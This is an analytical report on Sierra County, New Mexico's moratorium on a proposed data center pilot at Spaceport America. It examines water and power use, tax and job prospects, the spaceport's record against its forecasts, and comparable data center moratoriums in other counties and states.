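Bak has said publicly that drawing water from the air could produce a surplus for the parched region, Bowling reported. If one machine at the spaceport made the full 125,000 gallons, about 110,000 would remain after a 15,000-gallon fill. That is about a third of an acre-foot, enough to supply one household for a year or to cover one acre of farmland with the four inches of water that Rio Grande irrigators received in 2026.

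The machines could not support evaporative cooling. It would take more than 330 of them, each making 125,000 gallons a year, to supply 128 acre-feet. At the conventional rate, they would use 63,000 to 205,000 megawatt-hours a year, possibly more than twice as much electricity as the computers use. According to Latitude Media, AirJoule itself expects 100 of its units to meet only about 15% of the daily water needs of an average 100-megawatt data center.

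A trial at the spaceport or elsewhere could have tested the estimate. Arizona State University's *Arizona Atmospheric Water Harvesting (AzAWH) Testbeds* describes a national program to evaluate machines that collect water from air. An independent test at the Arizona testbeds, in a similarly dry climate, would have given residents better evidence than a sales presentation.

### What happened at Los Lunas and Project Jupiter

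Measured water use at Meta's data center in Los Lunas averaged 213.4 acre-feet a year from 2018 to 2025, mostly for cooling, according to *Data Centers and Water Use* (2026) by Nat Chakeres, general counsel of the Office of the State Engineer. That is about 15,000 gallons every two hours. Chakeres describes the center as solar powered, so a data center can run on solar energy and still use a lot of water.

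Project Jupiter shows how much a water estimate can change. Its developers promised Doña Ana County that they would use an average of 20,000 gallons a day, or about 22 acre-feet a year, and never more than 60,000 gallons. In April 2026, the state engineer's office said the project's two gas-fired power plants would need nearly a million gallons a day, or about 1,100 acre-feet a year. The office said it got that number from the project's own representatives (Haussamen, 2026, *Project Jupiter water use claim rankles opponents and supporters*).

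The two figures covered different things. The county's agreements allowed 20,000 gallons a day of potable (drinkable) water, and the developers had advertised closed-loop cooling for the computers. The power plants would use non-potable water from a sod farm's wells. There was an earlier hint of this in September 2025, when the New Mexico Economic Development Department (2025) wrote that the data center and its gas plant would both use closed-loop cooling, but the plant's system included a cooling tower, which normally loses water to evaporation. Some county commissioners who had supported the project felt misled because they had understood 20,000 gallons a day to be the total for all operations.

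The developers then changed the design. Oracle (2026) told state regulators in July that fuel cells, which produce electricity from natural gas without burning it, would replace the gas turbines. The fuel cells would need to be filled with water at startup and would need limited water after that. WNYC reported that the cooling and fuel cell systems together would take about 11 million gallons (about 34 acre-feet) and recycle it. Most of this appears to be a one-time need.

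The project's wells remain in dispute. As of August 31, the state Supreme Court had put a stay on the use of a replacement well, according to Chakeres.

Bak's estimate of 15,000 to 30,000 gallons for the spaceport's 10 megawatts would be 1,500 to 3,000 gallons per megawatt. Project Jupiter's 11 million gallons for 2,500 megawatts is 4,400 gallons per megawatt, including the water for its fuel cells. Bak's figure is moderately lower, which is believable for a small system with no fuel cells to fill.

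| Project and design | Water |
|---|---|
| Spaceport pilot with a closed loop | 15,000–30,000 gallons once, plus small top-ups |
| Spaceport pilot with evaporative cooling | About 59–128 acre-feet a year |
| Meta's Los Lunas data center | 213.4 acre-feet a year, measured |
| Project Jupiter's original gas plants | About 1,100 acre-feet a year |
| Project Jupiter's fuel cells and closed loops | About 34 acre-feet, mostly for the first fill |

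### What if a larger data center followed?

A 10-megawatt pilot with closed-loop cooling does not justify the fear that a data center would drain Sierra County's faucets, farms or hot springs. Filling the loop would take less water than many households use in a few months. Residents had better reason to worry about electricity, because the pilot would be a very large customer for a small electric cooperative, and the pilot's solar panels could not meet most of its demand.

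The risk to water would grow if the developer changed the cooling method, even if the project grew no larger. A pilot with evaporative cooling could use more than half as much water as Los Lunas. A 100-megawatt hyperscale facility with evaporative cooling could use about 1,280 acre-feet a year, six times the Los Lunas average. A closed loop like the one Bak described would need only 150,000 to 300,000 gallons for its first fill.

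If Bak had moved his full 2,000-megawatt Socorro proposal to the spaceport and used evaporative cooling, the data center could have consumed about 25,600 acre-feet of water a year, nearly as much as Elephant Butte Reservoir held in late August. Closed-loop cooling would have needed 9 to 18 acre-feet for the first fill, and electricity would have been the larger problem. A 2,000-megawatt load is at least two-thirds of the recent peak demand of all Tri-State's members combined. Supplying it with solar panels would take roughly 27,000 to 40,000 acres, more than the spaceport's entire area of about 18,500 acres.

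The county's concern about a successor to the pilot is justified even if the developer's claims about the pilot were accurate. A successful pilot would show that closed-loop cooling works at the site, but it would not require a later developer to use it. Project Jupiter's history suggests that a useful limit on water would have to cover both drinkable and non-drinkable supplies, and include water used by the power plant as well as the computers.

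## What could a data center bring the county economically?

A 10-megawatt data center at the spaceport would probably have brought Sierra County about a year of construction work and between three and 20 permanent jobs. The rent would have gone to state agencies. The county's largest possible gain was property tax. At New Mexico's two best-known data center projects, Meta's in Los Lunas and Project Jupiter, local governments gave up that tax in return for much smaller payments.

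Nobody published job numbers, a rent or a construction budget for the spaceport project before the land commissioner blocked it. Even the Sierra County Citizen's account of the closed August meeting has no such figures, so estimates have to come from other data centers.

### The case for building

Nevada officials estimated that one data center near Reno would support 16 permanent jobs and 489 construction jobs (Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development, *Colovore Reno 1 LLC Board Packet*, 2026). The permanent jobs would pay an average of about $90,000 a year, more than twice Sierra County's median household income. The construction payroll averages about $70,000 per job, so those jobs would probably last around a year. Bak's project may differ in size from the Nevada one, but data centers typically employ many people during construction and few afterward.

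Sierra County's workforce is too small to supply hundreds of builders, so many would have come from elsewhere. They would still have spent money in local motels and restaurants.

Rent would have helped the Spaceport Authority, which collected $6.4 million from tenants in 2024, nearly three-quarters of the revenue it earned itself. The authority depends heavily on Virgin Galactic. It has plenty of empty land, and a 50-acre site would take up less than 0.3% of its total, but its staff have little spare time. McLaughlin told legislators in January 2026 that "We're saturated" with the existing customers, Haussamen (2026) reported. A data center would need no help with launches, so it might have brought in rent without adding much work. The state land trust could have gained too, if the land commissioner had required a share of the rent as a condition of the sublease.

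A tenant outside the space business might also pay more tax. New Mexico charges a gross receipts tax, its version of a sales tax, but companies can deduct what they earn from launching spacecraft or preparing payloads, according to *Economic Impact of Spaceport America, 2019-2024* (Winingham, Erickson and Vargas, 2025). A data center would not obviously qualify for that deduction, although its sales to customers outside the state might go untaxed for other reasons.

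Some of the benefits would have gone to other counties. A speaker at the August meeting said Green Data's Australian partner hoped to build a factory for atmospheric water generators in Santa Teresa, which is in Doña Ana County.

### The spaceport tax

Residents have already paid for a spaceport that was supposed to transform the local economy. The spaceport tax adds 25 cents to every $100 of taxable sales in Doña Ana and Sierra counties. Doña Ana's voters approved it by only 270 votes in 2007, and it passed more easily in Sierra County the next year.

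Three-quarters of the money goes to the spaceport, mainly to repay construction bonds, and the rest to science and technology education in public schools. By 2014, Sierra County's share had paid for 100 iPads for Hot Springs High School and for new robotics programs, according to sierracountynewmexico.info's *How the Spaceport America Project Has Benefitted Local Students* (2014).

KVIA reported that Doña Ana County is repaying 95% of the debt and Sierra County 5%, because the tax rate is the same but Doña Ana has far more people. Doña Ana taxpayers contributed $90.25 million toward construction between 2010 and 2021, or about $7.5 million a year. The Sierra County Sun, a local news site, gave a lower figure for the tax's recent yield, $6 million to $7 million a year for both counties together. Connie Brown told the commissioners in July that Sierra County pays more than $16,000 a month.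 That is about $192,000 a year, or $17 per resident.

The amount is small, but officials' handling of the tax has caused resentment. They told voters it would end in 2028. The ordinances contain no end date, according to the Sierra County Citizen's *Spaceport is still at the mother breast*. The article puts the debt payments at $4.6 million a year through 2029 and the tax fund's balance at more than $40 million. If those figures are right, the fund holds about twice what the spaceport still owes on the bonds, although some of the money may be committed to other things.

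The spaceport has also spent the tax on more than construction. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the New Mexico Finance Authority let it use surplus tax money for its operating budget for one year in 2017, but refused to make this permanent. Some politicians objected that voters had meant to pay only for construction.

New Mexico legislators have questioned who controls the money. *House Memorial 60* (2025) describes a "substantial imbalance" between what counties pay and their say in decisions. A related proposal, *House Bill 396*, would have given Doña Ana County four seats on the regional tax board and Sierra County one. That split matches who pays, but it would have left Sierra County, where the spaceport stands, with little influence over the tax.

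### What the spaceport promised and what it delivered

New Mexico's economic development department paid for a 2005 study by the consulting firm Futron, which forecast as many as 3,460 jobs from the spaceport by 2015, according to a Bloomberg report in the NZ Herald. That is about the number of people now employed in all of Sierra County. Futron assumed that some rockets would reach orbit from the site and that an aerospace manufacturer would move nearby. It also counted more than 630 jobs from rocket racing and rocketry contests. In 2011 the spaceport's new director, Christine Anderson, disavowed the early projections as a "feel-good plan".

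Other forecasts for the spaceport were just as optimistic. SSTI's *New Mexico Gov. Wants $100M for Private Spaceport* reports that New Mexico State University predicted 2,300 jobs, and that another forecast, probably Futron's, predicted more than 3,500 jobs and $750 million in revenue in 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Ambitions are sky-high for New Mexico spaceport* (2006) reports that a study for the state predicted 5,000 jobs.

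The Spaceport Authority commissioned the later studies. *Spaceport America Economic & Fiscal Impact Analyses* (2020), by the accounting firm Moss Adams, counted 150 space-industry jobs. Winingham and two colleagues at New Mexico State University then estimated the spaceport's economic effect for each year from 2019 to 2024.

| Study | Who commissioned it | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Futron, 2005 | State economic development department | Up to 3,460 by 2015 |
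| New Mexico State University, around 2005 | Not reported | 2,300 by the fifth year |
| Study in the Los Angeles Times, 2006 | State of New Mexico | 5,000 when fully operational |
| Moss Adams, 2020 | Spaceport Authority | 150 existing; 516 more by 2029 |
| Winingham and colleagues, 2025 | Spaceport Authority | 313 direct and 790 total in 2024 |

The total of 790 includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where spaceport workers spend their pay. The fairest comparison is for 2020, because that year has both a forecast and an estimate. Winingham and colleagues estimated a total of 896 jobs and $197 million in economic output, each about a quarter of the forecast.

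They attribute only 56 direct jobs and 107 total jobs in 2024 to Sierra County, compared with 256 and 590 in Doña Ana County, where the authority and Virgin Galactic have offices. About 800 people worked at the site during construction. Darrell Green, an electrical subcontractor who was wiring the hangar in 2011, told Bloomberg he didn't expect "more than 20, 25 people" to work there once it opened. His guess was for one building, but it was a better guide to the local effect than the consultants' reports.

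State Senator Joseph Cervantes, who had not read the 2025 study, told Haussamen that university studies are "usually favorable" to whoever pays for them. The study's figures for tenants' jobs and construction spending come from the tenants' own survey answers. But in 2017 Chris Erickson, who co-wrote the study, criticized an earlier spaceport analysis for counting benefits and ignoring costs. In the 2025 study, he and his colleagues left out state-funded spending, but they did not compare the benefits with the roughly $250 million New Mexico spent building the spaceport.

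Even so, Sierra County has gained more from the spaceport, relative to what it pays, than many residents believe. It carries 5% of the debt and has about 14% of the jobs. According to the study, the spaceport generated $280,800 in local tax revenue there in 2024, which is more than the county's taxpayers contribute by Brown's estimate. But the benefit has been modest and officials had promised a transformation, so residents had good reason to discount the next set of promises.

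### Los Lunas: a large investment and a small tax payment

In 2016, Meta, then called Facebook, chose the village of Los Lunas, south of Albuquerque, for a data center. The village agreed to issue up to $30 billion in industrial revenue bonds over 30 years. Instead of property tax on the project, the company would make yearly payments to the village that started at $50,000 and stayed below $500,000.

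The first phase was supposed to create about 50 permanent jobs. Meta has since expanded the site, and several hundred people now work there. That is a gain for a small community, but it took years of construction and billions of dollars.

Besides Meta's payments, the village receives revenue from New Mexico's gross receipts tax, which applies to construction work. Every $100 million in taxable construction brings in $1 million for each percentage point of the local tax rate, and that $1 million is twice the most Meta would pay the village in a year. This revenue mostly stops when construction ends, so a village that relied on it for routine expenses would need a plan for the following year.

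### Project Jupiter: $165 billion in bonds

Doña Ana County used the same kind of bond for Project Jupiter, on a much larger scale. In an industrial revenue bond deal, the county takes formal ownership of the project and leases it to the company. Government property is exempt from property tax, so the company owes none. The company or its lenders buy the bonds, and the company's lease payments repay them. The county doesn't have to repay the bonds, which is why Bloomberg called them "phantom debt" in *AI Data Centers Near Tax Break With $165 Billion of Phantom Debt* (2025). The $165 billion is the maximum bond amount and doesn't commit the company to investing that much.

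WNYC reported that instead of paying property taxes, which would have totaled billions of dollars, the developers pledged $360 million for schools and local infrastructure, $50 million for the water utility and $12 million a year for the county budget. The $360 million and the $12 million a year may be the same money, since $12 million a year for 30 years is $360 million.

The developers also committed to at least 750 full-time and 50 part-time jobs within three years of opening, with average pay of $75,000 to $100,000. That is fewer than the 1,000 jobs that BorderPlex Digital, one of the developers, announced for its Santa Teresa campus in February 2025, seven months before the county's vote. The company expected those jobs to come from $5 billion in construction, according to the New Mexico Economic Development Department's *Governor announces partnership with BorderPlex Digital* (2025).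 The earlier plan included manufacturing and logistics, which employ more people per dollar than data centers do.

The state put more than $3 million into training 95 workers, or over $31,000 each, according to *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa* (D'Ammassa, 2026). D'Ammassa also raised the question of whether local residents were getting the jobs.

Doña Ana's commissioners approved the bonds four to one in September 2025. State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena said the public had known about the proposal for less than a month, and that the developers threatened to go elsewhere if the county delayed. Susana Chaparro, who cast the vote against, was still asking nine months later how many permanent workers the project would employ. Opponents sued the county, arguing that the commissioners had voted on incomplete documents.

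State legislators had a similar complaint about an amendment they passed in 2025 on microgrids, small power systems that can run separately from the main grid. A BorderPlex lobbyist had promoted the idea in committee, where the amendment's sponsor introduced her as an "energy expert". *How a law to allow microgrids made way* (Guzmán, 2026) reported that the amendment helped clear the way for Project Jupiter. Representative Kristina Ortez, who had expected the amendment to help hospitals and schools, said she felt "hoodwinked".

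### What would a 10-megawatt project be worth?

Scaling Project Jupiter down to 10 megawatts gives about three jobs and $48,000 a year for the county. But staffing does not shrink in proportion, because keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes four or five employees. A number closer to the 16 jobs in the Nevada estimate is therefore plausible, though Bak's plan for a demonstration site might have needed fewer.

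Full property tax would bring in much more than a scaled-down version of Project Jupiter's payments. Under a common rule of thumb, a data center's buildings and their power and cooling equipment cost $10 million per megawatt, excluding the computers. At that cost, the spaceport project would have been worth $100 million. New Mexico taxes property on a third of its value. At an assumed rate of $25 per $1,000 of taxable value, the first year's tax would be about $830,000, split among the county, the schools and other local bodies. The tax would fall as the equipment aged.

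That estimate holds only if a tenant's buildings on state land are taxable and the county doesn't waive the tax to attract the project. Los Lunas and Doña Ana County waived it for companies that could have built in other states. Bak had already spent five years pursuing a small site at the spaceport, so Sierra County might have had less need to offer him a tax break. But given his record, he might not have finished the building, and an unfinished one would have brought in very little.

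### Other ideas for the county

The moratorium's supporters and opponents both had other industries in mind. The commissioners preferred aerospace and related work at the spaceport. Nate Stephens wanted a geothermal and brackish-water district at Las Palomas gap, though the Sierra County Citizen's account of the hearing mentions no investor or cost. Elsewhere in the region, the developer BorderPlex agreed to explore desalinating brackish water in Santa Teresa with the water company EPCOR. In Sierra County, anyone drilling for hot or brackish water would first have to show that the wells wouldn't damage the hot springs that bring in tourists.

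Tourism, which the farmer Dawz Cochran preferred to data centers, needs no new industry. The spaceport has not been much of an attraction for Sierra County. It had more than 60,400 visitors in 2024, but its guided tours leave from Las Cruces, and Winingham and colleagues attribute only 27 jobs across New Mexico to out-of-state visitors.

A small increase in tourism could still bring in as much money as a small data center's payroll. Winingham and colleagues estimate that an out-of-state visitor spends $328 a day. At that rate, 12 more such visitors a day would spend about $1.4 million a year, as much as the payroll for all 16 permanent jobs in the Nevada estimate. Hotels and restaurants would spend part of that on supplies from outside the county, and the jobs it supported would pay less than data center jobs, but the money would not depend on one company.

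## How does Sierra County's moratorium compare with others?

Four New Mexico counties paused data centers between June and October 2026. Sierra County's pause is tied for the longest and covers data centers of any size. However, it has the weakest legal form, because Socorro and Santa Fe counties passed ordinances and Grant County modeled its pause on Socorro's ordinance. In other states, some moratoriums have led to new rules, permanent bans or lawsuits, but most are too recent to have had any results.

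### The four New Mexico counties

| | Socorro | Santa Fe | Sierra | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2026 | June 9 | June 30 | July 21 | October 22 |
| Length | One year | 18 months | 18 months | One year |
| Legal form | Ordinance | Ordinance | Resolution | Probably an ordinance, like Socorro's |
| Scope | Data centers and related infrastructure on unincorporated land | County development permits | County approval or support | Probably similar to Socorro's |
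| Size threshold | None reported | 1 megawatt | None | Unclear |
| Study process | Advisory committee of experts and residents | County staff, with at least two progress reports | Ten subjects, with nobody in charge | Unclear |
| Project behind it | Green Data's plan with New Mexico Tech | None | Green Data's pilot at the spaceport | Site Layer 1's gas-powered data center |

Santa Fe County planned its moratorium the most carefully. The first draft covered only data centers of 100 megawatts or more, according to a June announcement that Teresa Seamster attached to a public comment on Project Jupiter. The commissioners lowered the threshold to one megawatt so that nobody could avoid the rules by building a 99-megawatt data center, Bowling reported. The draft would have exempted a project the size of the spaceport pilot, about 10 megawatts, but the final ordinance would not.

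Santa Fe County also told its staff to write enforceable standards, including requirements for monitoring noise and waste heat, and to assess the effects of data centers on groundwater and on acequias, the community irrigation ditches of northern New Mexico. Nobody had proposed a data center there, so the county could do this work without a developer waiting for a decision.

Socorro County's advisory committee has a harder job, because the county has no zoning and many residents have never wanted any. Before the June vote, some residents worried about how a moratorium would look to other employers. Michael Hanover told the commissioners that Socorro had a declining population and should be open to "responsible business," KANW reported. Bak welcomed the committee and said his data center would bring the area $50 million a year "at full operation," but KANW's report gives no calculation for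 the figure.

Grant County, in the state's southwest corner, acted because of a legal notice. On August 27 the company Site Layer 1 announced in the Silver City newspaper that it would seek an air quality permit for a data center on a ranch near Hachita, Searchlight New Mexico reported. The data center could burn 2.3 million cubic feet of natural gas an hour, enough to generate roughly 250 to 350 megawatts at typical efficiencies. The company did not mention water in the notice, but Allyson Siwik, who runs a local environmental group, estimated that the project could use up to 6,500 acre-feet.

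Commissioner Nancy Stephens used Socorro County's ordinance as the basis for her proposed one-year moratorium. A developer of the data center addressed the commissioners before they approved a moratorium on October 22, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County commissioners approve data center moratorium* (2026).

The ranch is a mix of private, federal and state land, so Grant County may run into the same problem as Sierra County if the developer chooses a site on the public part. As at the spaceport, a state official had some power over the project. James Kenney, the state's environment secretary, heads the department that decides on the air permit, although it has no authority over greenhouse gases. He told the company in early September that the notice was "insufficient community engagement" for a data center.

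A county's rules generally don't apply inside town limits, so towns have to decide for themselves whether to adopt a moratorium. Silver City, the seat of Grant County, was considering one in October (KRWG, 2026, *A data center explores a potential future in Grant County and more*). Raton, near the Colorado line, had already signed a memorandum of understanding with a developer when its commissioners voted on June 9 to postpone their decision on a moratorium (Bowling, 2026, *Small northern New Mexico city postpones decision on data center moratorium*). State legislators were discussing how long a statewide moratorium should last (Gentin and Bates, 2026, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*).

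Sierra County's moratorium will be the last of the four to expire, unless another county extends its own. Socorro County's one-year moratorium ends around June 2027 and Santa Fe County's 18-month moratorium at the end of December, so Sierra County could read their rules before its own expires. This could be useful because Sierra County has little money for studies. Socorro County's rules would be the better model because Santa Fe County is amending a detailed land development code, and Sierra County has no zoning ordinance to amend.

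### How many places have paused data centers?

*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counts 270 cities and counties that had adopted data center moratoriums in 2026 as of September 10, and another 25 that had extended one. Its headline figure of 632 also includes places that had only introduced a proposal or asked staff to study one. Adhikari works for GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings for developers, and used an AI model to sort the records, so the counts are approximate.

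Other counts are lower. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban by August, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). But a Georgia Tech tracker listed almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone, which suggests that many are missing from the league's list. By early August, most states had at least one local moratorium, and officials mostly intended them as pauses while they wrote standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

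Most moratoriums run for six to 18 months, and 12 is the most common length, so Sierra County's 18 months is at the long end. S&P Global (2026) reported that Montgomery County, Maryland, also chose 18 months but covered only data centers of at least 25 megawatts. That threshold would have exempted the spaceport pilot.

Sierra County's resolution does not define what it restricts and has no exemptions. Both omissions are common. In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) examined the text of 348 moratoriums on data centers, solar and wind farms, and battery storage. About 59% did not define what they were restricting, and 77% had no exemptions.

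The Sierra County moratorium's legal form is a bigger problem. Bommarito found that most states require an ordinance for a moratorium and that one adopted by resolution can be void. He advises local governments to assign the study work to specific staff and to start drafting permanent rules by the moratorium's midpoint, which in Sierra County is April 21, 2027.

### Hill County, Texas

The Hill County moratorium lasted 23 days. Commissioners passed it 3–2 on May 12 after the county attorney, David Holmes, warned them that they could be sued, The Texas Tribune reported. The developer RCM Hill then sued for $100 million. On June 4 the commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium and adopted a checklist for data center developers in its place (Goldenstein, 2026). They wanted to protect taxpayers from the cost of losing the lawsuit, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center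 moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

RCM Hill later dropped the suit, and the county paid $100,000 toward its legal fees, KXXV reported. The same payment would cost Sierra County about $9 per resident.

County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the commission, called the moratorium a success in June. He said some of the less honest developers had left and that the county had learned of projects it hadn't known about. After the settlement, he said the lawsuit "still feels like a loss in many ways".

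Sierra County has a better legal position than Hill County, Texas. RCM Hill argued that Hill County had exceeded its powers. New Mexico counties have zoning power, which Texas counties generally lack. Sierra County also restrained only its own officials.

Hill County's commissioners had hoped the state would see their vote as a request for help. In July, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to freeze new grid connections for data centers during an audit of their power and water use, according to Torys' *Stuck in development* (2026). Brassell said the county had helped get the state's attention. A more likely cause is that large customers, about 90% of them data centers, had requested 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, more than five times what the whole state uses.

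### Imperial County, California

Imperial County imposed its moratorium by ordinance and still lost in court. Its supervisors voted unanimously on June 16 to freeze data center projects for 45 days (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*). Imperial County said they extended the freeze in July by ten and a half months, to a total of one year. The freeze applied to a large AI data center that the developer Sebastian Rucci wanted to build. inewsource (2026) reported that he had already sued over the first vote and promised to challenge the extension too.

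California counties can pass this kind of urgent moratorium only if they find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. In Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), dated August 21, Judge Jeffrey Jones directed the county to set aside both ordinances. The supervisors had cited "concerns regarding adverse effects" near homes and schools without saying what the effects were. Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, described this as a lack of evidence, but Jones's objection in August was narrower. He wrote that if the county had stated facts showing how the projects would cause harm, he would not have questioned whether those facts were true.

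On August 31, Imperial County (2026) said it was drafting a new moratorium to address the ruling. Nine days later, another judge, L. Brooks Anderholt, overturned the data center's approval because officials had illegally shielded the project from state environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*).

The California law does not apply in New Mexico, and Sierra County's commissioners did name specific harms, mainly to water supplies and farming. But the case is a warning if they want to replace their resolution with an emergency ordinance, because they would have to declare an immediate danger to the public. That would be hard to justify for a 10-megawatt project with closed-loop cooling, especially one that the land commissioner has already blocked.

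### New York's statewide pause

New York became the first state with a moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order covers data centers that use or could use 50 megawatts or more. Torys and some others give the threshold as 20 megawatts, but according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, that number comes from a bill that the Legislature passed in June and Hochul did not sign.

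New York's order pauses only certain state environmental permits, and only where officials have discretion over whether to grant them. Local governments can still issue their own permits, so a data center that needs none of the paused state permits may be able to go ahead (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*). Sierra County, by contrast, can withhold local approvals but has no control over state ones.

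The two law firms also disagree about how long the pause lasts. WilmerHale says it lasts one year, while Davis Wright Tremaine says it lasts until the state finishes an environmental study that has no deadline.

The spaceport pilot would have been too small to fall under New York's order. Even a larger version might have been exempt, because the order excludes facilities used mainly for research and the spaceport had described the project as a testing and demonstration facility.

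Maine's legislature voted to bar data center permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

### What happens after a moratorium?

Adhikari found only eight moratoriums that had ended by September 2026: local governments had repealed five and let three expire. Several places show the range of outcomes:

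| Place | What followed |
|---|---|
| Social Circle, Georgia | The city passed regulations and let the moratorium lapse |
| Logan County, Colorado | The county moved to adopt permanent regulations so that it could lift the moratorium |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | The county extended the moratorium through March 2027 |
| Monterey Park, California | Voters approved a permanent ban |
| Olive Branch, Mississippi | A developer sued, and the city repealed the moratorium almost immediately |
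| Chatham County, North Carolina | A developer sued to invalidate the moratorium |

WilmerHale expects many moratoriums to end as Social Circle's did, and advises developers that the rules a government writes during a pause may matter more than the pause. Route Fifty reported that at least 28 cities and counties have passed data center ordinances, including zoning changes. Some of them may never have had a moratorium.

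A moratorium can also last much longer than first planned. DeKalb County's began in July 2025 and was supposed to last 100 days. With the extension, it will last about 20 months, longer than Sierra County's. Adhikari says repeated extensions are a sign that a temporary pause is turning into a ban, particularly when the promised study remains unfinished.

Monterey Park's ban passed in June 2026 with 88% of the vote, and only another public vote can undo it. Residents had organized against a particular data center, whose developer withdrew. Adhikari argues that a specific project tends to push a community toward a ban, while places with no project tend to choose a pause and a study. Santa Fe County fits this pattern, but Sierra County had a specific project and chose a pause, and San Marcos, Texas, banned data centers when nobody had proposed one inside the city.

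The Chatham County case shows that a developer needs to have spent money after receiving county approval to have a strong claim. The company there says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the land could be used for one. Bak had no comparable permit from Sierra County.

None of this shows how often a data center wins approval after a moratorium ends. Adhikari tracks government actions in meetings rather than construction, and a large data center takes years to plan and build. Hill County is the closest example, because RCM Hill was still proposing its project when it settled.

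### Do developers move to the next county?

If a developer responds to a moratorium by moving to the next county, that county faces the same dispute. Sierra County residents feared this in June, when Bak's plan in Socorro County had just collapsed and his talks with the spaceport became public.

The dates only weakly support this explanation. Bak's talks with the spaceport came before his Socorro plan, and New Mexico Tech withdrew a week before Socorro County adopted its moratorium. The moratorium therefore did not cause him to lose that site, though the threat of one may have contributed. After the Socorro plan failed, the spaceport was the only New Mexico site he was known to be pursuing. His attention may have shifted to Sierra County, but the pilot was a separate and much smaller project.

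Grant County may not be another case. Site Layer 1 published its notice five weeks after Sierra County's vote, but the rancher whose land it wanted said talks with developers had begun more than a year earlier, before any of the New Mexico moratoriums.

Brassell's claim that some developers left Hill County is better evidence that a moratorium can drive projects away, but he did not say where they went. They may also have had no serious plans to build.

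Moratoriums have spread from place to place. Adhikari found 88 jurisdictions whose meeting records cited another community's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. Lisa Cacari Stone, who co-sponsored Santa Fe County's moratorium, mentioned the Socorro dispute before the vote, and Grant County copied Socorro's approach. This spread may eventually leave developers fewer places to go, but only four of New Mexico's 33 counties had adopted a moratorium by the end of October.

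### Objections and replies

Developers say moratoriums cost communities money. In Hill County, their representatives told commissioners that data centers would help pay for schools and roads. Commissioner Jim Holcomb said developers were calling him as late as 10 p.m. the night before the vote. President Trump also argued for data centers in August, saying that if he were a mayor or governor who could get a big one, "I would absolutely want it." The local benefits can be real, and a county can still negotiate for them after a pause, though the developer may not wait.

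Delay is expensive for a company that has to meet deadlines for a grid connection. RCM Hill argued that the moratorium threatened its ability to meet the standards for connecting. Aton reports that differing local rules also add time and expense. Adhikari argues, however, that a place with finished rules may be more predictable for builders than one that never paused. Developers get that benefit only if officials finish the rules.

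The legal objection to county moratoriums is that counties lack the authority to pass them. State Senator Paul Bettencourt made this argument in Texas and asked the attorney general to investigate counties that had passed one. Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thought Hill County had good legal grounds because its pause had an end date and a purpose. The county settled before a court could rule on the question.

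Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that governments should not single out data centers when the underlying problem is growing demand for electricity. Her argument is reasonable where many industries are growing at once, but less persuasive in Texas, where data centers account for most new requests for power, or in Sierra County, where one small data center could use as much electricity as all the county's homes. Huddleston also says local communities are best placed to make decisions about data centers, which supports letting counties choose a moratorium.

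Brookings, a Washington think tank, makes a different criticism, that moratoriums will not slow construction nationally and may calm residents temporarily without solving anything. It wants governments to use them to gather data, require more transparency from companies and negotiate over benefits. Sierra County's commissioners were trying to protect local water and power, so it hardly matters to them whether the data center goes up in another state. But the criticism that moratoriums don't solve anything applies to them if theirs expires before they have done the studies.

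Some cities negotiate with a developer instead of pausing. Route Fifty reported that St. Louis obtained about $15 million in community benefits, along with commitments on hiring and wages, in return for a proposed data center. Sierra County would have had less to bargain with because the spaceport project was small and the county did not control the land.

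## What could change before the moratorium ends in January 2028?

New Mexico gets a new governor and a new land commissioner on January 1, 2027, and both have promised to restrict data centers. Later that month, state legislators plan to take up a statewide moratorium. The state, unlike Sierra County, can control what happens on the spaceport's land. But most of the state measures under discussion are for large data centers, so a 10-megawatt project could be exempt.

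The county commissioners can also extend, replace or repeal their own moratorium at any time. The main dates are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The new governor and land commissioner take office |
| January 19 to March 20, 2027 | The Legislature meets for 60 days |
| About June 18, 2027 | Most laws from that session take effect |
| December 8, 2027 | Last day to publish notice of a county ordinance, if it is to take effect under the usual procedure before the moratorium ends |
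| January 18, 2028 | The Legislature's next regular session opens |
| January 21, 2028 | The county's moratorium ends |

The 2027 session is therefore the only regular one that will finish while the moratorium is in force.

### The Legislature

Four Democratic legislators announced in July 2026 that they would introduce a moratorium on new large-scale data centers. They are Representatives Micaela Lara Cadena of Mesilla, Angelica Rubio of Las Cruces and Eleanor Chávez of Albuquerque, and Senator Carrie Hamblen of Las Cruces. During the pause, the state would develop a way to evaluate water use, energy demand, emissions, effects on electricity customers and benefits to communities, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *State Lawmakers To Introduce Data Center Moratorium In Upcoming Legislative Session*.

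When the sponsors, Lara Cadena and Rubio, presented the idea of a statewide moratorium to a legislative committee in Socorro on August 11, they had not settled which data centers it would cover or how long it would last (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Democratic lawmakers discuss possibilities for proposed statewide data center moratorium*). In early December, Gentin and Bates reported that legislators were still working out its length and the rules that would follow it.

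The bill's size threshold will determine whether it applies to the spaceport pilot. A threshold of one megawatt, like Santa Fe County's, would cover the pilot, but New York's 50 megawatts would not. The Legislature has power over state land, so a bill with a low threshold could stop a data center at the spaceport regardless of the land commissioner's position.

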